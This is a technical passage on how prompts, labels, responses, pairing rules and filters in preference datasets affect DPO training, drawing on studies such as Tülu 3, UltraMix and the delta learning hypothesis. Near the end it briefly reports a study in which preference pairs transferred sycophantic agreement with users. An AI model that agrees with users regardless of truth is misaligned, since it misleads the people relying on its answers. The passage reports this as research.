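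Whether the model has already seen the prompts in SFT matters less. The developers compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT data with unused prompts from the same collections, and the unused ones did slightly better. But with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, adding only those reused from SFT gave a better average than adding both reused and new prompts. The final mixtures contain both kinds.

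The subject of the prompts has a less predictable effect. The developers made three sets of synthetic prompts, aimed at instruction following, mathematics and coding. The instruction-following set improved IFEval and the average score. The mathematics and coding sets did not improve the skills they targeted, and they slightly lowered the average score.

Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the origin of its prompts and trained on each part separately. Most of the parts differ too much in size for a fair comparison, but two had about 20,000 prompts each. Training on Flan v2, a collection of prompts from academic tasks, gave an average score of 58.9, and training on ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, gave 57.9. ShareGPT was 1.4 points better on instruction following but 2.2 worse on truthfulness and 3.8 worse on safety. Another part held 811 prompts from TruthfulQA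 itself, and training on it lowered the truthfulness score by about a point, though the set may have been too small to learn from.

### Changing the labels

To isolate the labels, a researcher has to keep the prompts and responses fixed and have someone else judge them. The developers of Tülu 3 did this with five models as labellers, on the same 10,000 prompts and responses from UltraFeedback. As *Tulu 3* reports, the DPO models trained on these labels had almost the same averages:

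| Labelling model | Average | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 |

The spread is 0.7 points overall and about 3 on AlpacaEval. The developers chose GPT-4o largely because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast for large batches. All five labellers were capable models, so the experiment cannot show how poor a labeller would have to be before it made the trained model worse.

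Labels can also differ in form. A rater can give each response a single overall score, or give per-aspect scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which the developer then averages. UltraFeedback includes both kinds of label, so Ivison and colleagues compared them on the same responses. Training on the per-aspect labels gave an average evaluation score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall labels. Scores for reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following were each about 2 points higher with per-aspect labels, while those for the other categories were slightly lower. Averaging several scores may cancel some of the rater's errors and break ties between similar responses.

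Ivison and colleagues also pointed to HelpSteer, which has per-aspect labels and nearly matched HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. This comparison is weaker evidence because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Even the 0.7-point difference on UltraFeedback is small enough that it could be partly due to chance variation between runs.

Human and AI labels are harder to compare fairly. In the 2024 experiment, the closest to a fair comparison is AlpacaFarm, which has one set of labels from humans and one from GPT-4. The GPT-4 set gave an average of 56.9 and the human set 56.2, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. HelpSteer2's weak results in the benchmark by Djuhera and colleagues don't show which kind of label is better either, because it was the smallest of the five datasets and a judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

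Djuhera and colleagues also checked existing labels with an outside reward model. It agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs, at similar rates for UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and HelpSteer2, which has human labels. The two kinds of label may therefore be about equally noisy, but the reward model was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which may have raised its agreement with GPT-4's labels. Disagreement also does not show whether the label or the reward model was wrong.

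Automatic labellers can also disagree with each other. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, compared a reward model with a language model acting as judge on the version of UltraFeedback made for Tülu 3, and the two ranked the responses differently for 10,000 prompts. Training on the reward model's selection gave better results, but the paper does not report by how much. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats both kinds of system as annotators whose preferences researchers should compare with people's. It argues that these preferences may be less rich and accurate than human ones, but that in practice they control what the trained model writes.

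The distinction between human and AI labels is also becoming less clear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, gave language models almost the same instructions as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. It removed the sentences about using language models and, for models that could not browse, those about web search. The human annotators evidently had access to these tools, so a "human" label may already contain some of a model's judgement.

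Labels can also come from users instead of hired annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies labels from users who compare two responses. Users are plentiful and ask about things they want to know, but they have less reason to check an answer carefully. Chatbot Arena's votes come from a similar source. Models trained on those votes had low averages in 2024, which shows that training on what users like can have side effects, though other groups of users might well vote differently.

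### Changing the responses

Ivison and colleagues sorted the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middling and weak groups and built a 10,000-prompt dataset from each group's responses. Models trained on these datasets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. They concluded that the strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered less than the labels. This holds for the one older model they tested, but later work by Pan and colleagues on the quality of chosen responses suggests otherwise.

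*Tulu 3* includes a different test, which kept the prompts of three existing datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref) but used the developers' own pipeline to make new responses and labels. The new versions did better than the originals, which shows that a developer can gain from updating responses and labels while keeping old prompts. In HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's labels replaced human ones, but the responses changed too, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4o labels better than people do.

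People can also write both responses in a pair. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO on such pairs. The preference margin grew in every combination of model and dataset, but the model also came to assign lower probability to human-written responses. When the starting checkpoint had already had SFT on the same pool of human responses, DPO moved the model's writing away from human writing in all four settings. Without that SFT, DPO moved it closer in three of the four. Training on human-written pairs therefore does not reliably make a model write more like a person, because the effect depends on the starting checkpoint.

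### On-policy responses in a fixed dataset

Most public datasets contain responses from models other than the one being trained. DPO then raises and lowers the probability of text that the model might never have produced, which may do little to correct its own mistakes. One remedy is to generate responses from the SFT checkpoint before DPO begins, label them and put them in the dataset. This takes much less compute than generating new responses throughout training.

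The Tülu 3 developers tested whether on-policy responses help by building three sets of preference pairs from the same prompts. In the off-policy set, other models wrote both responses. In the on-policy set, the SFT checkpoint always wrote one of the two. The third set mixed both kinds of pair. *Tulu 3* reports that including on-policy responses improved the overall score. The developers began their final mixture with 19,444 on-policy pairs and 96,911 off-policy pairs, so about a sixth of this initial set was on-policy.

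Pan and colleagues measured how the benefit depends on the rest of the data. They used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, and averaged each result over three runs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the checkpoint generated eight new responses and a reward model picked the best. If this response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected response.

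| Chosen responses | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, replacing a tenth of the pairs (about 4,200) raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.9 points, a large gain for so few new pairs. Replacing a fifth added nothing further. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was only 1.9 points. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that on-policy responses improve good data but cannot make up for bad data.

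The gain with poor data may be even smaller. The scores in the 0% row match those Pan and colleagues report elsewhere for a dataset with worse chosen responses than the ones they describe here. The dataset that fits their description had a win rate of 26.7, which would reduce the gain to 1 point. The good and poor datasets also differ in their rejected responses, which could also explain the contrast.

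It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the responses being on-policy. The paper's main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the detailed procedure lets them become chosen responses when they score higher. Some pairs may therefore have gained a better chosen response as well as an on-policy one. A cleaner test would add equally good responses from another model to the same prompts. The improvement also did not extend to TruthfulQA, where scores fell by about 2 points in the runs with good chosen responses, so a team that cared mainly about truthfulness would have preferred the original data.

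## How chosen and rejected responses are paired

When a developer has several scored responses to a prompt, training on some pairs improves the model more than training on others. Choosing good pairs takes almost no extra work, since the responses and scores already exist, but it can change the length-controlled win rate by more than ten points.

### Pairing rules

Suppose a reward model gives five responses to one prompt the scores −0.93 (A), −3.22 (B), −4.18 (C), −4.90 (D) and −8.54 (E). These are the average scores of five quality tiers that Pan and colleagues built for UltraFeedback prompts, so the gaps between them are realistic. Only the differences between scores matter, so a negative score does not mean a bad response. Suppose also that a large model wrote B, a small model from the same family wrote D, and an editor improves C, raising its score to −2.68.

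| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A | E | 7.61 |
| Best against random | A | B, C, D or E | 2.29 to 7.61, average 4.28 |
| All pairs | Higher score of each two | Lower score of each two | 0.72 to 7.61, average 3.38 |
| Larger model against smaller | B | D | 1.68 |
| Edited against original | Edited C | C | 1.50 |

Current recipes commonly pair the best response to a prompt with the worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models. The developers sampled several responses from each SFT checkpoint and had a judge score them from 1 to 10. They kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, with looser limits for safety data. Zephyr's developers instead paired the best response with a random one from the rest. Pan and colleagues cite 2024 experiments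 by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst.

Pairing every response with every other gives the most data from each prompt. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, made ten pairs from each set of five responses, or 237,260 candidate pairs before filtering. But extra pairs from the same responses may add little, as the UltraFeedback experiment in the previous section showed.

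The larger-against-smaller rule labels its pair correctly here, but it would have marked the lower-scoring response as chosen if the small model had written B and the large one D. Editing gives a more controlled contrast because the two responses differ mainly in what the editor changed. The code pairs described earlier also use editing, but there the edit produces the rejected response rather than the chosen one.

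### What the best possible DPO model looks like

Pan and colleagues derived a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss on a given set of pairs. Write $\pi_c(y\mid x)$ for the probability that response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_r(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

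The reasoning is short if the chosen and rejected responses come from independent draws. When two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear together in a pair, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_c(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_c(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's odds match these odds. The logarithm of the model's odds is the implicit margin, so $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must equal $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Rearranging gives the formula.

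DPO therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, which need not be the most common chosen responses. A smaller beta strengthens this effect. If a response is four times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, the formula multiplies its reference probability by 4 at a beta of 1 and by about a million at a beta of 0.1, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training stops well short of that, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its end point.

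Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. This is true in the special case where beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the optimum is then exactly the distribution of chosen responses. It is not true in general. Suppose, for example, that every response is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good one half the time.

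| Good responses among the chosen | Good responses among the rejected | Good responses at the optimum, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 10% | 86% |

In the top row, the chosen responses are worse on average than the reference model's own, yet the optimum is better than both. Improving the chosen responses has the same effect here as worsening the rejected ones, so the formula alone gives no reason to care more about the chosen side. Pan and colleagues' argument for caring more about it depends on what data is typically like. Two sets of rejected responses may differ mostly in text that is rare among the chosen responses, in which case swapping one set for the other hardly changes the optimum. Whether real datasets are like this is an empirical question.

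The result does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but it does assume:

- independent draws, which is reasonable when two models answer separately but not when the best and worst responses come from the same batch, or when one response is an edit of the other;
- a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, with enough data and training to reach the minimum;
- overlap between the two sets, because a response that never appears among the rejected makes the ratio infinite.

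*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the problem from the other end and asks which rejected responses would lead DPO to a desired target model, $\pi^*$, if the chosen ones came from the reference model. Setting $\pi_c=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula above and solving for $\pi_r$ gives

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

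At a beta of 0.1, if the target makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the ideal rejected set contains it at about 0.8 times its reference rate, before rescaling. A slight contrast is therefore enough in principle if it favors the right responses, though finite data and noisy labels probably make a larger one necessary.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

To test their argument, Pan and colleagues used the same Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and UltraFeedback prompts as in their on-policy experiment, and again averaged results over three runs. They gathered responses from several sources, scored them with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. They trained for two epochs with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

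| Chosen | Rejected | Average reward margin | Length-controlled win rate | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
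| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

The length-controlled win rate ranged from 33.6 to 36.5 when the best response was always chosen and the rejected one varied, but from 25.8 to 36.5 when the worst response was always rejected and the chosen one varied. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses cannot explain this difference, because best against low and medium against worst have similar margins but win rates almost 8 points apart.

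Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. On TruthfulQA, high against worst beat every pairing that used the best response except best against worst, so a clearly bad rejected response seems to help there. GSM8K scores barely changed. Win rates again depended more on the chosen response in a smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when the rejected response varied and from 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen response varied.

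Replacing the chosen response while keeping the rejected one changes both the quality of the chosen response and its margin over the rejected one. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues also built some datasets with different chosen responses but similar margins, and others with identical chosen responses but different margins.

| What changed | Change in average chosen score | Change in average margin | Gain in win rate |
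|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large margin | +2.17 | +0.09 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, small margin | +3.03 | −0.15 | 7.1 |
| Wider margin, same chosen responses | 0 | +1.62 | 1.4 |
| Wider margin, same (slightly lower-scoring) chosen responses | 0 | +3.17 | 0.8 |

The paper's best evidence is that improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while keeping them the same and widening the margin with lower-scoring rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4. Per unit of reward score, improving the chosen response had at least 2.5 times the effect of lowering the rejected one, and usually far more.

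However, a single reward model defined quality throughout, and the largest differences were in scores given by a judge. If the reward model and the judge both favour the same style, such as longer or more polished answers, some of the apparent effect of quality could be an effect of style. The length correction deals with only part of this. All the runs also started from the same checkpoint, which had plenty of room to improve on AlpacaEval 2.

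### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on such responses should make the model worse, because it trains the model to copy them. Preference learning can instead move the model in the direction from the worse response to the better one, and beyond the quality of both.

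The first test used a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The experiment confirms that DPO can push a model far beyond its chosen examples, though here the result was useless.

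Geng and colleagues' main experiment used the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues, with Tülu 3's 271,000 preference prompts. Tülu 3 collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues replaced this procedure by using one small model's response as the chosen response and an even smaller model's as the rejected one.

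| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average | Trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small pair performed as well as the original data and avoided about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, its labels agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on them gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size rule's labels.

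"Weak" needs some qualification. Qwen 2.5 3B matched the SFT checkpoint on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH against the checkpoint's 31.2 and was also ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. Those three benchmarks show some of the biggest gains, so part of the improvement may have come from learning from a model that was stronger on those tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is a cleaner test because it scored 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the checkpoint's 76.0. Training on its responses still raised the checkpoint's score to 79.8.

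Geng and colleagues then trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average score difference between the chosen and rejected models up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the checkpoint's own level, but added little beyond that. Two pairings, with 72B responses chosen over those from the 32B or 14B model, made the checkpoint worse. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely along with the bad.

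They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Roughly, the difference between two weak teachers points towards the correct answer, and when there are many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely point in the same direction as the student's.

### Strong against weak in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute used this idea for OLMo 3 Think, with reasoning traces and answers from Qwen3 32B as the chosen responses and those from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. One reason, according to *Olmo 3*, was that few open models expose their reasoning, which made ranking responses from a diverse pool less suitable.

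On a subset of ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3. More supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on those responses paired with the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while IFEval scores fell from 79.7 to 75.2. In a separate single-run comparison, the gain remained after reinforcement learning, which reached an average of 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 directly after SFT.

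Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so this is not a case of improving a strong model with responses from two weaker ones. The result does show that training on a model's responses directly can hurt, while training to prefer them over worse ones helps. The developers suggest that the checkpoint had already learned from better examples in SFT. For the Instruct version, they combined strong-against-weak pairs with judge-ranked pairs from a wider pool of models and found that each kind of pair gave some additional benefit.

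### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers' experimental results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Pan and colleagues say that a model can't learn to do better than the chosen responses. The results with small models contradict this, as does the formula, whose optimum can be better than the chosen responses. But Geng and colleagues found that very weak chosen responses gave smaller gains, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that quality matters. Both found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses eventually stops helping much.

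The remaining disagreement is whether it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than those of the model being trained. Geng and colleagues found little benefit, while Pan and colleagues found a large one on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues may have found less because they averaged over 11 benchmarks, which dilutes a gain in judged chat quality. Another possible reason is that Pan and colleagues ranked responses against each other but not against the model's own, so their lower tiers may have been worse than what the model already produced. Scoring the model's own responses on the same scale would help settle this.

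The quality of the chosen responses may also matter more when the model can still learn by imitating them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached a win rate of 35.8, close to the 36.5 for DPO with best against worst. The chosen responses were good examples to copy, so their quality mattered. The rejected responses contributed something too, since DPO scored 5.1 points higher than fine-tuning on TruthfulQA and 3.3 higher on IFEval. In OLMo 3, copying no longer worked, so the gain had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

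### Tests of strong-against-weak pairing in 2026

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* is the most direct later test, and its results are much less favourable. The researchers took the judge-ranked preference data for OLMo 2 1B and regenerated all the responses with one larger and one smaller model. The original data improved all six chat models they trained. With pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, half of the models got worse, and the others either did not change or scored well below what they reached with the original data. The OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint gained 4.8 points on average from the original data, but lost 0.1 points on average across the datasets built from a single pair of models.

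The proposed explanation is that the model learns to recognise which generator wrote a response instead of which response is better. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen response always comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the chosen response 80% of the time, guessing at random when both or neither response has them. More data from the same two models does not make bullet points less predictive, because the models still differ in the same way. When many models generate the responses, the same feature appears in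 both chosen and rejected responses and predicts the label less accurately.

The data contain such clues. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such length difference but still gave poor training results, and formatting alone was often enough to tell the two responses apart. The researchers did not remove these clues and retrain, so they did not establish that the clues caused the poor results. They also tried drawing responses from nine models and ranking them by the models' benchmark scores, without a judge. This worked better than the average single model pair for three of four trained models, raising Gemma 2 2B's gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but results were still well below those from the judge-ranked data.

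It is unclear why Geng and colleagues did so much better. They also trained a second checkpoint, OLMo 2 7B SFT, on their pairs, and it averaged 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with its original preference data. The two studies used different generators, prompts and benchmarks, and most of the later study's models had already finished chat training. The rule's results seem to depend on details that nobody has yet isolated.

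In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the size rule agreed with known answers in 84.5–89.1% of decidable pairs for tool-use tasks, but only about 66% for reasoning tasks. Most pairs were undecidable because both answers were wrong. Preferring answers from a 7-billion-parameter search model over those from its 3-billion-parameter version also lowered a stronger model's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that pairs of the OLMo 3 type can pass on a tendency to agree with the user even when the training data are unrelated to it.

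Preference pairs may improve a model even when the chosen response is no more correct than the rejected one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on responses to 3,500 mathematics problems, pairing correct and incorrect answers in all four possible ways. Every combination, including incorrect answers chosen over correct ones, raised the score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Either the responses differed in some other useful way or part of the gain had little to do with the labels. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found a larger effect from the choice among equally correct answers. Letting the model judge which correct and incorrect answers to pair, instead of picking them at random, raised its first-attempt success rate by 5.4 points.

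### How bad the rejected response should be

The best-against-worst rule produces more extreme pairs as the number of samples grows. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this can make the trained model worse. They generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

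The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean rather than the minimum. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Rejecting a response one standard deviation above the mean gave only 34.6. With a suitable rejected response, win rates rose as the chosen response improved, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings checked, which may mean that the pairs were too easy and the model overfitted.

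Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the far tail, such as the worst of 200, which is about 2.7 below. This also explains why pairing best against worst could give the best results in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which had only five tiers.

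The gain from extra sampling is modest. With 400 samples, the recommended rule reached a win rate of 49.1, while pairing the best response against the worst fell to 42.0. An earlier run by SimPO's developers reached 48.2 by pairing best against worst with just five samples. A team with a small sampling budget can probably keep pairing best against worst.

Results on narrow score gaps are fairly consistent. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found higher AlpacaEval 2 scores from pairs with larger score differences. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues instead that better rejected responses are more informative because DPO gives almost no weight to pairs the model already separates easily. But every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so a wide reward margin becomes a problem only if the model learns the pair quickly.

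The right choice also depends on which failures the developer wants to remove. The DharmaOCR team kept responses that had degenerated into broken text as rejected examples, to train the model to stop producing them. A rule that avoids the worst responses would have discarded many of those examples.

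## Which finished pairs are kept and how datasets are mixed

The common filters for a finished preference dataset measure quite different things:

| Filter | What it computes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Whether an outside reward model also prefers the chosen response | Pairs it would label the other way |
| Prompt quality | A judge's rating of how clear and specific the prompt is | Vague or incomplete prompts |
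| Prompt difficulty | A judge's rating of how hard the task is | Usually very easy prompts |
| Reward margin | The difference between the two responses' scores or ratings | Usually narrow margins |
| Implicit margin | The difference in log-ratios under a model that has already had DPO | Wide or narrow margins, depending on the method |
| Duplicates | Whether a prompt appears more than once | All but one of the pairs with that prompt |
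| Task balance | Each kind of task's share of the data | Pairs from over-represented tasks |

Researchers use "difficulty" both for hard prompts and for pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. A pair can be difficult in one sense but not the other. For example, a hard mathematics problem may have one correct response and one that is obviously nonsense.

### When a reward model disagrees with the label

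Djuhera and colleagues' label check, mentioned earlier, used FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. It agreed with the dataset labels 70–80% of the time on four of their five datasets. Agreement was higher on the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a planted bug is easier to detect than a slightly less helpful paragraph.

This does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. If the labels are correct with probability $a$, the reward model with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

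$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the reward model and the labels were each right about 85% of the time, they would agree on about 75% of pairs, and each would be wrong in half of the disputed pairs. If the reward model were right only 80% of the time, the same 75% agreement would require the labels to be right about 92% of the time, and the label would be correct in nearly three-quarters of the disputes.

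Some evidence suggests that the labels are unreliable. UltraFeedback reported human agreement of only 59–68%, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the label for those pairs arbitrary. The evidence for the reward model is weaker. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a second reward model, from the Skywork project, and found similar distributions of margins on two datasets, but the two models could still disagree about individual pairs.

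Dropping pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label can help even if the model is no more accurate than the labels. In the example where both are right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, about 97% of the remaining labels are correct, although half of the discarded ones were correct too. Real errors are probably not independent, because near-ties are hard for any rater, so the real benefit is likely smaller.

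When Djuhera and colleagues removed the disputed pairs from each of the five datasets and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the rest, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten cases. The disputed pairs were therefore probably less useful than the others, whether the original labels or the reward model was right about them. Reversing those labels and training again would test more directly which was right, since scores should rise if the reward model is usually right and fall if it is usually wrong.

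*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses a much stricter filter that keeps a pair only when several evaluators agree, which left 1,871 of 54,236 candidate pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 7.85 on MT-Bench before training on these pairs and 7.80 afterward, though the other preference-learning methods tested scored lower.

### UltraMix, version by version

Djuhera and colleagues combined several filters to build UltraMix, a mixture of all five datasets. They proceeded as follows:

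1. They kept a pair only if a Llama 3.3 70B judge rated the prompt "good" or "excellent" and the task harder than "very easy", and FsfairX agreed with the label.
2. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
3. Where a prompt appeared more than once, they kept the pair with the highest-scoring chosen response. This left 170,000 pairs.
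4. They added back about 17,000 pairs, for a total of 187,000.
5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, accepting some prompts of only average quality. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

| | TuluDPO | 170,000 | 187,000 | 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of 14 benchmarks | 53.96 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |
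| Llama, IFEval | 80.35 | 79.38 | 80.19 | 81.13 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.24 | 65.61 | 68.06 | 69.05 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.78 | 61.45 | 63.85 | 63.32 |
| Qwen, average of 14 benchmarks | 59.56 | 60.48 | 61.62 | 62.05 |

The first version barely beat TuluDPO on Llama, and would have lost without its large gain on TruthfulQA. It did worse on instruction following and code with both models. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to selecting for quality and reward, which removed too many useful instruction-following examples. Their breakdown by task supports this for instruction following. Information-seeking pairs fell from 38.3% of TuluDPO to 31.4% of the new mixture, which was also smaller, so their number dropped from about 105,000 to 53,000. Reasoning pairs fell from about 25,000 to 10,000.

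This explanation fits the code results less well. Coding pairs rose from 12.4% to 21.5% of the data, and their number also rose slightly. About 10,000 of them came from Code-Preference-Pairs, which gave Llama its best HumanEval score when used alone, so a shortage of suitable examples seems unlikely. Llama's HumanEval score fell by the equivalent of fewer than three of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the drop may be partly noise.

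It is also unclear which additions restored performance. The main text describes the 17,000 added pairs as mathematics and code, but the task shares imply that nearly 10,000 of them were for information-seeking and reasoning. In the last step, the shares by source imply that TuluDPO grew by about 12,000 pairs and UltraFeedback shrank by about 9,000, which are far larger changes than adding 3,000 pairs would produce. The final gain of 0.7 points on Llama therefore can't be credited to 3,000 well-chosen examples.

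The ablations, in which the team left out parts of the recipe, raise a similar problem:

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix recipe, label-agreement filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix recipe, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the label-agreement filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
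| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

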